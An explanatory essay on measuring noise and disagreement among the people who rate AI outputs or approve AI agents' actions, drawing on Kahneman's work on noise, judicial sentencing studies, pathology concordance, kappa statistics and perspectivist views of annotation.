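# Using AI to audit inconsistency in human oversight decisions

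## Noise, bias and the people who supervise AI

In human oversight of AI, people check what AI systems produce and do. Some score a chatbot's answers so that its developer can train it on the scores. Others label answers as harmful or safe, or decide whether an AI agent may take the action it proposes. They often disagree about the same case, and a person who sees a case twice may decide it differently the second time. An audit of inconsistency measures how large these differences are. Researchers have long measured such differences by hand in the decisions of doctors and judges. Two newer questions are whether an AI system can do the measuring and what people should do with the results.

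Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three certified psychiatrists 360 AI-written answers to messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other mental health problems. After 90 minutes of practice and discussion, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight questions. One question was about boundaries, meaning how clearly the model had stated its limits and pointed the user to professional help. Rater A gave 170 of the answers a 4 for boundaries, and Rater C gave 163 of those 170 a 2.

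Each of the 163 answers received a 4 from one psychiatrist and a 2 from another. In the scoring guide, a 4 stands for "clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted", and a 2 for an answer with no disclaimer that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. The two descriptions seem incompatible. A supervisor who averages the scores gets a 3, which stands for a partial disclaimer from a model that is still a little too directive, and neither psychiatrist thought that. In interviews, Rater C explained that a high mark required the model to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A accepted any answer that made no claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. These explanations suggest that the raters had different standards, not that one of them had misread the guide, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled.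 However, their panel was small, and each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so it is unknown how often a rater would have scored the same answer differently a second time.

### What overseers do

Scores like these matter because developers train models on them, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) describes the three steps OpenAI's researchers used to train a model to summarise text. First, people compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the summarising model to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, so any habit or mistake it has learned from them affects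 every score it gives. A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on the preference data directly.

Reward models commonly rest on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between two numbers, the rewards of the two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

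If raters pick A over B in 75% of comparisons, the trained model's scores for A and B differ by about 1.1. The gap is the same whether every rater picks A three times in four, or three quarters of the raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, so it can't be used to distinguish inconsistency within raters from stable disagreement between them.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt all three assumptions they identify behind RLHF: that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many answers recovers the truth where people differ. In one dataset, they found a person who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

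Other overseers rate harm, and developers use their labels to train safety classifiers, which separate safe text from unsafe. Researchers also use the labels to publish harm rates. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, two raters labelled each response as harmful or safe. Where the two agreed, they called 17.5% of the responses harmful. A fifth rater then settled the 143 disputed responses and called 57 of them harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. A different fifth rater might have produced a different overall rate.

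An AI agent carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and a human overseer approves or rejects the steps it proposes. Often only one person reviews each step, and only once, and most steps are harmless. When no second opinion is recorded, a strict overseer and a lenient one can work side by side for months without either noticing that they differ.

### Bias and noise

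People might call both of those overseers biased. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book on human judgment, uses the word more narrowly. It describes teams at a shooting range. A team whose shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye is biased, and a team whose shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye is noisy. Bias in this sense is the average error, in one direction, of a set of judgments. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Prejudice can cause either. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), an essay on cancer radiotherapy, points out that a psychological bias adds to statistical bias when people share it and to noise when it differs from person to person.

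A noise audit has several people judge the same cases independently and measures how much their judgments vary. It doesn't require correct answers, which makes it attractive for AI oversight, where they are often missing. However, agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their judgments are correct, because they may share the same bias.

Variation in judgments counts as noise only if it is unwanted. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that he had in mind organisations that want to decide with one voice, and that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Before anyone can call the gap between the two psychiatrists noise, someone must decide that the developer wants a single standard for boundaries, and that decision can't be made through statistics.

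Two equations connect these ideas. The first concerns accuracy:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is what one gets by squaring each judgment's error and averaging the squares. Kahneman, whose interest in noise began with insurance underwriters who judged identical cases very differently, calls the equation trivial but important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. The second equation divides up the noise of a whole group, or system noise:

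system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise arises because some people are harsher on average than others. Pattern noise arises because people react differently to particular kinds of case. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. Wahid and colleagues count it as part of pattern noise and give tiredness and time pressure as causes.

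In an invented example, Ann, Ben and Cal rate the harm in four AI answers from 0 to 10, and the correct scores are known, which is unusual.

| | Drug dosage advice | Crude joke | Political summary | Lock-picking guide | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Cal | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Item's mean | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Correct score | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

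System noise is calculated from the columns. The three scores for the dosage advice differ from their mean of 6 by 4, −2 and −2 points, and the average of the squared differences is 8. The same calculation gives 2.67 for each of the other three answers. The average over all four answers is 4, so system noise is the square root of 4, or 2 points.

Level noise comes from the raters' means of 7, 5 and 3, which differ from the overall mean of 5 by 2, 0 and −2 points. The average square of these differences is again 2.67, and its square root gives level noise of about 1.6 points. To find pattern noise, we predict each score from the item's mean and the rater's usual severity. Ann averages 2 points above the group, so her predicted scores are 8 for the dosage advice and 6 for the joke, but she gives them 10 and 4. Ben's scores differ from his predictions by the same amounts in the opposite directions,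 and the remaining eight scores match exactly. The squares of the four 2-point differences add up to 16, or an average of 1.33 over the twelve scores, and the square root gives pattern noise of about 1.2 points. The equation holds, since 2.67 and 1.33 add up to 4.

The row of correct scores brings in the first equation. On average the raters score 1 point too high, so bias is 1. The mean squared error of the twelve scores is 5, which is 1² plus 2². (The sum is this simple because the group overshoots every item by the same amount. Where bias varies between items, one squares it item by item and averages.)

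Cal's mean is as far from the group's as Ann's is, so an auditor without the bottom row would find the two equally deviant. Yet Cal's mean squared error is 1, compared with 3 for Ben and 11 for Ann. If all three gave the group's average, the noise would disappear and the overall mean squared error would fall from 5 to 1, but everyone would be one point too harsh and Cal would be no more accurate than before.

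Each cell holds only one score, so the table cannot separate Ben's lasting views on drug dosage from his mood that day unless he scores the same answer again. The bottom row may also not exist, because some judgments have no true value. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of research on doctors, distinguishes predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, which have no true value to compare against. Rating how harmful a joke is seems to be an evaluative judgment. The second equation still works for such judgments, but the bias term in the first cannot be calculated.

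In real data, the differences between raters can be almost entirely level noise, meaning that some raters are more severe than others overall. The four raters in *DisaBench* ranked categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their median scores ranged from 2 to 4. How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. A rater's severity cancels out if the same person judges two answers and the developer only needs to know which is worse. But if the developer deletes every answer that scores above 3, which answers are deleted depends heavily on how severe the rater is.

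### Agreement and kappa

Many oversight decisions are a plain yes or no, and for these researchers tend to report agreement. Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two people decide alike. It flatters people who say yes to nearly everything, since they will agree nearly always even if neither of them reads the cases. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

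kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each kept their own rate of saying yes but chose the cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) work through sets of 100 cases, each judged by two observers. The table below presents three of these sets as if two overseers had each reviewed 100 actions by an agent. The last column adds a measure of agreement on rejections alone, calculated as twice the number of actions both overseers rejected, divided by the sum of their individual rejection counts.

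| Both approve | They split | Both reject | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Agreement on rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 | 86% |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 | 40% |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0% |

In the second row, one overseer approved 90 actions and the other approved 85. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.85 for approvals plus 0.10 × 0.15 for rejections, or 0.78, and kappa is 0.07 divided by 0.22. The overseers in the third row agreed more often than either of the other pairs, although each rejected five actions and they never rejected the same one.

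Researchers disagree about how far to trust a low kappa. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who annotated AI output agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct. The paper cites an adjusted kappa of 0.853 as confirmation that disagreements were rare. But the adjusted figure is just twice the percentage agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 92.6%, and it would be 0.80 for the two overseers who never rejected the same action. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* makes a fair criticism of kappa too, noting that it gives no credit to raters who agree because they correctly see that most cases are alike.

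The problem is common in AI safety, where violations are often rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared human annotators of coding agents with an AI judge, Gemini-3-Flash. Kappa was 0.85 on a measure of file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that rarely occurred. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa for this reason. Raw agreement helps, but it would not expose the overseers in the third row. Agreement on rejections is the more useful figure for people whose job is to stop rare bad actions.

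### What an AI auditor could do

An AI auditor could enter this work in three roles, and the arguments for and against it change with the role.

An AI auditor could measure noise across a whole group of people. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) did this without an AI auditor in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, which examined the human labels researchers use to test language models. They found enough noise to move estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent. (They compute pattern noise differently from the worked example above, so their figures for it are not comparable.) AI could also help decide which prompts need more human raters. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), human raters agreed more with one another on prompts where AI ratings clearly separated the two responses, so a developer could send the remaining prompts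 to more people. An audit of this kind doesn't change any decisions, but the danger is that a manager will mistake low noise for accuracy or principled disagreement for carelessness.

An AI auditor could flag single decisions for a second look. But Kahneman told Nesterak that noise is a statistical phenomenon, which nobody can identify in any particular judgment, so a flag can mean only that a decision departs from what the auditor predicted. An auditor that flags every score two or more points from the item's mean would flag all four of Cal's scores, the best in the table. An auditor that allowed for each rater's severity would flag none of Cal's scores, but it would flag Ann's and Ben's scores for the dosage advice and the joke, including Ben's 4 for the dosage advice, which was one point from correct. A flag also doesn't reveal the cause. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating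 Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes between real differences in how people interpret a task, lapses of attention, and cases where a rater finds two options reasonable and has to pick one. Of these, only a lapse of attention is plainly the rater's mistake.

AI could instead advise the person who decides, by showing a suggested score or a reason before the decision is final. Advice changes the decisions themselves, and it may correct mistakes or lead many people to make the same one. Preference data that a developer gathers this way partly reflects the AI's advice, so a later audit would find less noise even if the decisions had not improved. Wahid and colleagues see a similar risk in hospital meetings where doctors discuss a cancer case, and suggest that each doctor write down a recommendation before the discussion starts. An AI adviser could likewise wait until the overseer has recorded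 a first decision.

There are three views on how to use such systems. One is that inconsistency is error, because people who do the same job should reach the same decision on the same case, and that AI should help reduce it. Another is that disagreement provides information about unclear cases, vague rules and differing values, which developers lose if they average the decisions. The third is that AI should only flag unusual decisions for people to review.

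## The case that inconsistency is error

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that when people who do the same job decide the same case differently, the difference is usually error, and that organisations should measure and reduce it. Their argument rests on the old moral premise that like cases deserve like treatment. For courts, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) stated this as the principle that a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge he gets. Even without knowing the right sentence, we can tell that if one judge would send a man to prison for three years and another for twenty, at least one of them would be treating him wrongly.

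The rest of the argument rests on evidence about how far professionals disagree, what the disagreement costs and why their managers don't notice it.

### The insurance audit

While advising a large insurer, Kahneman proposed that many of its underwriters, who set the premiums for insuring risks, should price the same risks. The company wrote routine cases about financial firms that wanted cover against fraud, and each underwriter read a case and put a dollar value on it. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, 48 underwriters took part. Kahneman described the study in a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, which is quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019).

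The underwriters had to work alone. As Sibony points out in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, people who have already heard the boss's figure drift towards it, which hides part of their disagreement. The question must also be precise, because two underwriters may both call a customer risky and still have very different premiums in mind.

Kahneman also asked the company's executives to guess how much the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters would differ, as a percentage of their average.

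relative difference = |A − B| / ((A + B) / 2)

The insurer's executives expected underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10%, as with $9,500 and $10,500. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), citing the book, reports that the median difference was 55%. Premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by that much, because the gap of $7,200 is 55% of their $13,100 average. For claims adjusters, who decide how much the company pays out, the median difference was 43%. (In interviews, Kahneman has put the figures at about 50% and 58%.) Kahneman and his coauthors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much they would expect similar expert judgments to vary, and the median answer was again 10%. An investment firm later ran its own audit, in which all its analysts valued a company from the same accounts, and found an average difference of 44% between any two of them.

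Kahneman told Cowen that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time". That claim goes further than the audit, which compared different people's prices for the same risk. An underwriter's main job is to tell one risk from another. If one customer should pay $10,000 and another $200,000, underwriters who differ by half on each will still put the two in the right order. Finding out whether noise outweighs the useful part of a judgment requires comparing the variation between people with the variation between cases, as a study of judges did in 1981.

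One reason the executives were surprised is that an insurer normally gives each customer to one underwriter, so nobody learns what a second one would have charged. In Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Kahneman also blames what psychologists call naive realism, in which each of us believes we see the world as it is and assumes that competent colleagues see the same thing. He told McKinsey Quarterly that some organisations have evidence of noise but prefer not to look at it, because it makes people look bad and the organisations don't know how to intervene.

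### Why the errors add up

Noise does harm even when the errors average out to zero, although a common reply is that high and low judgments cancel out. Suppose the right premium in the example is $13,100, which is the average of the two quotes. The customer who was quoted $9,500 accepts, and the insurer carries the risk for $3,600 too little, while the customer who was quoted $16,700 goes to a competitor. Sibony argues that the company has made two costly mistakes and that neither offsets the other. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The same reasoning applies to people who approve the actions of AI agents. When one overseer blocks a harmless command, that does not undo a harmful one that a colleague let through.

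Errors do cancel when someone averages the judgments before acting on them. If the errors of n people are independent, the noise in their average is the noise of one person divided by the square root of n. Averaging the assessments of four interviewers therefore halves the noise, which is how Kahneman explains Google's practice of having at least four people assess each job candidate. By the same formula, averaging the prices that twelve underwriters set for the same risk would leave 29% of the noise, although Kahneman told Cowen that it would eliminate noise. Averaging would not reduce bias or any error that the twelve had in common.

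A reward model learns from thousands of preference comparisons. Random slips by raters push the recorded preference between two answers towards 50%, which narrows the gap between their rewards but doesn't usually change which answer gets the higher reward. The argument that errors add up is therefore weaker for raters than for an overseer whose single decision takes effect immediately.

### Judges and identical cases

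The most striking evidence cited for this view comes from the courts. In 1974 Partridge and Eldridge ran an experiment for the federal judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Fifty judges received five presentence reports (probation officers' files on convicted defendants) a week for six weeks. Twenty of the reports came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and the organisers chose them to represent the circuit's ordinary work. The table gives the prison terms for five of the twenty, leaving out fines and any later probation. Between 45 and 48 judges sentenced each of these defendants, so the twelfth-shortest and twelfth-longest terms mark off roughly the most lenient and most severe quarters of the judges.

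| Offence | Lightest | Twelfth lightest | Median | Twelfth heaviest | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 3 years | 8 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| Bank robbery | 5 years | 7½ years | 10 years | 15 years | 18 years |
| Selling narcotics | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | probation | 3 years | 3 years | 4 years | 7½ years |
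| Transporting stolen securities | probation | probation | probation | 6 months | 3 years |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Without the five heaviest and five lightest sentences, they still disagreed in 12. Long-serving federal judges agreed with one another no more than newer ones did.

Very few judges were consistently severe or consistently lenient, so level noise explains little of the variation. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's later summary of the study describes some judges who were lenient with drug traffickers and harsh on white-collar offenders, and others who did the reverse, which would be pattern noise. But Partridge and Eldridge themselves found no pattern that explained why nearly every judge was severe in some cases and lenient in others. Some of the variation may have been occasion noise, which the study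 couldn't measure because each judge sentenced each defendant only once.

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, designed their study to separate these sources. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges in their chambers in the autumn of 1979 and showed them 16 cards, each describing an invented robbery or fraud through seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record. Each fact took one of two extreme values: the offender had either no record, for example, or twelve arrests and four convictions. The researchers balanced the combinations across the cards so that they could measure the effect of each fact separately. The main analysis covers 208 judges. Their average prison sentence was seven years, and its variance divided as follows:

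| Source of variation in prison time | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% |
| Some judges harsher than others on average | 21% |
| Interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to particular cases | 34% |

The second row is the square of level noise, and the third is close to the square of pattern noise. Clancy and colleagues traced 22.8 of the third row's 34 points to judges who gave different weight to particular facts, and about half of those 22.8 points to disagreement over how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery. Differences between judges accounted for about as much of the variation in sentences as differences between crimes and criminals did. Judges would probably have accounted for a larger share on an ordinary docket, because the extreme values on the cards made the cases unusually easy to tell apart. *Noise* puts the average gap between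 two randomly chosen judges at three and a half years, while Kahneman put it at four in an interview with UBS.

A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books calls a judge's steady leniency a bias, while Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call it level noise. Both descriptions are accurate, because the leniency is the judge's average error when an auditor studies that judge alone, and part of the variation among judges when the auditor studies the whole court.

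Level noise can be enormous in asylum decisions. *Noise* cites a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Over enough cases, random assignment should give each judge a similar mix of applicants, so a gap that large must come mainly from the judges. Economists have used the same principle to study bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas. But admission rates reveal only level noise. Two judges who each admit 40% of applicants look consistent, but given the same applicants, they might admit entirely different people.

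### Whether judges take invented cases seriously

A judge who reads a card for an interviewer has no defendant in front of him, and nobody goes to prison because of his answer. Partridge and Eldridge called this the "paper defendant" problem. They doubted that meeting the defendant would make judges agree more, since a man who made a good impression would probably get a lower sentence from everyone. They worried more that judges had given the experiment less thought than they give to real sentences. If so, experienced judges should have disagreed less about familiar crimes, where habit could replace careful thought, but they didn't. The experiment also removed one real source of inconsistency, because in practice different probation officers describe similar defendants differently.

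In another check for carelessness, Clancy and colleagues asked judges later in the same interview how much a fact such as the use of a weapon ought to matter, then compared the answers with its effect on those judges' sentences. Some of the correlations exceeded 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with random answers. They still warned readers to treat their percentages as signs of how much judges disagree, not as exact measures of what happens in court. *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), from the criminal defence blog Simple Justice, adds that such studies leave out the lawyers. Good advocacy may well change a sentence, although it could as easily widen the differences between judges as narrow them.

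The best evidence that people disagree about sentences even when they pay attention comes from a Polish judicial examination, studied by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett (2025) and described by the Institute of Criminology at Cambridge. The 232 candidates spent six and a half hours on one court file of more than 100 pages, then wrote a sentence and justified it. For the same offender, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine, and prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. The candidates' careers depended on the result, so inattention can't explain much of this disagreement. They weren't experienced judges, and with only one offender nobody can separate level noise from pattern noise, but trying to satisfy examiners should have pushed them towards the expected answer.

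### The same person on another day

Kahneman told Cowen that whether judges have had lunch affects their decisions. The best-known evidence is a study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) of 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session and returned to about 65% after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of cases wasn't random. The parole board tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) showed by simulation that much of the drop could occur if judges avoid starting long cases just before a break, because favourable rulings take longer. A fall from 65% to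 nearly zero would be an extraordinarily large effect for hunger, and scheduling seems more likely to have caused most of it.

The argument of *Noise* doesn't depend on the hungry judges. Kahneman told Contagious that the really important source of variation is the lasting part of pattern noise. Medicine also offers better evidence of occasion noise, because researchers can show a doctor the same slide twice. In a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, Kahneman and three co-authors reported that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two ratings correlated at only 0.61. If both readings are equally noisy and their errors are independent, about 39% of the variation in a set of ratings would not reappear on a second reading.

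*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a paper on a new way of imaging tissue, cites research in which pathologists saw the same breast biopsies again after six months. They repeated their own diagnosis far more often for invasive cancer than for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) is the largest comparison between different pathologists. The study had 115 pathologists each read a set of 60 biopsies without seeing one another's answers, and the researchers compared their readings with a reference diagnosis from three experts. Of the 6,900 readings, 5,194 (75.3%) matched the reference. The table compares these results with those for repeated readings. DCIS (ductal carcinoma in situ) is cancer that has not spread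 beyond the milk ducts.

| Diagnosis | Matches the pathologist's own earlier reading | Matches the experts' reference |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 96% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% |
| Atypia | 53% | 48% |

The columns come from different exercises, so small differences between them mean little. Pathologists agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with themselves. This suggests that disagreement over atypia comes more from slides the same person could read either way than from settled differences of opinion between pathologists.

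The overall figure of 75.3% does not reflect the error rate that patients face, because atypia made up 30% of the readings, far more than in ordinary practice. The reference diagnosis is also a judgment. HealthDay's *Accuracy High for Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy* (2015) notes that all three experts agreed on only 75% of cases when they first diagnosed them independently.

Performance reviews may be the closest parallel to rating AI answers, because in both a person scores someone else's work on a scale. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that about a quarter of the variation in performance ratings reflects the employee's performance and the rest is noise.

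### Rules and algorithms

Kahneman says the main advantage of rules and algorithms is that they are free of noise, so they give the same answer every time they receive the same problem. Sibony points to studies, some of them 60 or 70 years old, in which even a simple formula did slightly better than experts who considered each case individually. The experts noticed details that the formula missed, but they weighted those details differently each time, and this inconsistency outweighed the benefit of noticing them. Kahneman told Nesterak that the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up marks for a few signs such as heart rate, removes noise among physicians almost completely.

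Sibony concedes that this advantage has limits, since an algorithm trained on biased human judgments may repeat their bias. He recommends checking algorithms for bias rather than rejecting them all. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) takes the same position on government agencies, arguing that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination but that well-built ones could reduce it.

Identical answers also require identical inputs. If two probation officers describe the same man differently, even a perfectly consistent algorithm can give two different answers about him. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. A developer can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the wording of the question may still change the answer. Kahneman's claim is therefore true of a fixed formula but only partly true of a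 chatbot used as an auditor.

The economist Arnold Kling, who reviewed the book for Econlib, thinks the book's argument leads further than its authors admit. He writes that reducing noise means asking people to behave more like machines, and that machines will always be better at that. Sibony answers that data are often missing, that decision-makers resist and that people on trial want a human judge. Where humans stay in charge, he and his co-authors recommend "decision hygiene", which includes judging separate parts of a problem independently, putting off an overall impression until the end, and comparing cases with one another instead of scoring each alone. Developers already use such comparisons when they ask raters which of two answers is better. This cancels out differences in severity between raters, but two raters with different priorities will still choose differently. Several experiments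 have tested whether feedback from a machine can reduce the remaining noise.

Kling also takes a lesson from manufacturing, where engineers learned that simplifying a product's design is more effective than training more inspectors. For AI oversight, this would mean rewriting an unclear scoring guide before correcting the people who use it.

### Discretion and the price of consistency

Many lawyers reject the premise that judges ought to agree. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from TRAC, a research centre that collects court data, says that differences between judges are not in themselves evidence of unwarranted disparity, because a just sentence requires enough discretion to consider all the circumstances. But judges have discretion so that they can respond to the facts of a case. In the 1974 and 1981 studies every judge had the same facts, so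 the defendant's circumstances cannot explain why the sentences differed.

Differences in values are harder to dismiss. Clancy and colleagues asked each judge about the goal of four of the sentences. A majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give the longest terms, and those who hoped to rehabilitate him tended to give the shortest. Among 116 judges who answered further questions, differences in outlook and background explained about 40% of the variation in average prison time. The most important factors were their views on the purposes of punishment, their politics and the region where they sat. These judges applied different theories of punishment, much as the two psychiatrists who scored AI answers applied different standards for boundaries.

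Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would still call the result noise. On their view, judges in the same court system should sentence consistently, and a defendant shouldn't get extra years because his case went to a judge who believes in deterrence. This is a strong reply, but it supports a different remedy from the one for careless errors. If judges disagree about what prison is for, someone with the authority should settle the question. Averaging their sentences would only combine their theories into a compromise that perhaps no judge holds.

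Congress tried to make sentencing more consistent in 1984, when it set up a commission to write guidelines that bound judges to a range of sentences for each kind of case. Variation fell significantly. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and the disparity in sentences doubled, according to strategy+business. Kahneman told Nesterak that judges were happier. In an interview with Issues in Science and Technology (2022), he said that judges found even the suggestion of uniformity threatening. He considers this resistance a practical problem, because people who feel that a rule has turned them into automatons will sabotage it, so an organisation has to persuade them that the method helps them do their job.

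The authors accept that reducing noise can cost too much. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that it is probably worth the effort when a company decides what to pay for another firm, but not for every decision. Each independent opinion added to an average costs the same but removes less noise than the one before. The second removes half of the squared noise, while the tenth removes only about 1% of the original amount. A developer might therefore pay for two reviewers when an AI agent asks to delete a database, but only one when it asks to rename a file.

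Strict rules also have drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. They leave little room for unusual cases, can discard information that only one person has, and may hold an organisation to values its members no longer share. *Noise* devotes its last chapters to seven objections of this kind and concludes that noise reduction "remains a worthy and even an urgent goal". Kahneman also conceded to Cowen that noise is very useful when there is selection, but said that without it "noise is just a cost". Evolution needs random variation to select from, and so does an organisation that lets its people try different approaches and keeps the ones that succeed.

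## The case that disagreement is information

Many researchers who study how people label text belong to a school called perspectivism, which holds that raters often differ because their values and experiences differ, or because a text has more than one reasonable reading. They would object to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who call it noise when two judges give the same man different sentences because they disagree about what prison is for. According to *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about AI harm, perspectivists want developers to preserve and model disagreement instead of treating it as a flaw. Their case is strongest on questions of offence, harm and political balance, which have no established correct answers.

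### What a majority vote discards

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 online posts, each of which three crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Developers usually train a model on whichever label got the most votes. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the disagreement this discards. The three raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so the raters agreed that the post was bad but differed over how bad. Posts whose final label was "offensive" were the most contentious, with raters split on 67.9% of them, compared with 35.5% of normal posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that raters draw the line between offence and hatred in different places.

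The raters might also have been careless. The dataset allows a partial check, because raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels for these 405 posts, at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This is good evidence that they had read the same thing. It doesn't rule out haste, because a slur is easy to spot, and a rater could highlight it and then pick a label without much thought. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three raters per post are too few to distinguish a real difference in thresholds from a mistake.

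A larger panel gives a better view of who disagrees. In the DICES dataset, 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in the same 350 conversations. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the labels of different groups. In one conversation, the user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot praises the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough, which college-educated raters considered unsafe and raters with no education beyond high school considered safe.

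It's hard to call either group mistaken. Some people think a chatbot should correct a false belief and others think it should politely move on, but a majority vote records one of these opinions as the correct label. Most of the demographic groups in the study had concerns of this kind that disappeared from the majority's labels. (Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age or education causes the differences, and they warn against predicting any individual's view from a group's.)

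### Jury learning

Even if no label is correct, a website still has to decide whether to remove a comment. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that whoever builds a classifier to make such decisions should choose openly whose judgment it follows. They demonstrated the idea on a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment. The raters had also given their gender, race, politics and other details.

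The system first learns to predict the score each rater would give to a comment that none of them has seen. It bases each prediction on the comment's text, the groups the rater belongs to and the rater's own habits. This works much like a film recommender, which predicts what you will think of a film from your past ratings and those of people with similar tastes.

Next, the person in charge chooses the make-up of a twelve-person jury. It might be six women and six men, or it might change with the subject, with more Black women when a comment is about a Black woman. The system randomly draws twelve raters who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this for 100 different juries of the same make-up, and the median of the 100 averages is the verdict. In the study, a comment with an average of 1 or more counted as toxic.

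Suppose seven jurors would rate a comment 2 for toxicity and the other five would rate it 0. The average is 1.17, so the comment counts as toxic. If two of the seven were replaced by people who would rate it 0, the average would be 0.83 and the comment would stay up. Gordon and colleagues' software searches for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows how narrow the decision was and whose votes it depended on.

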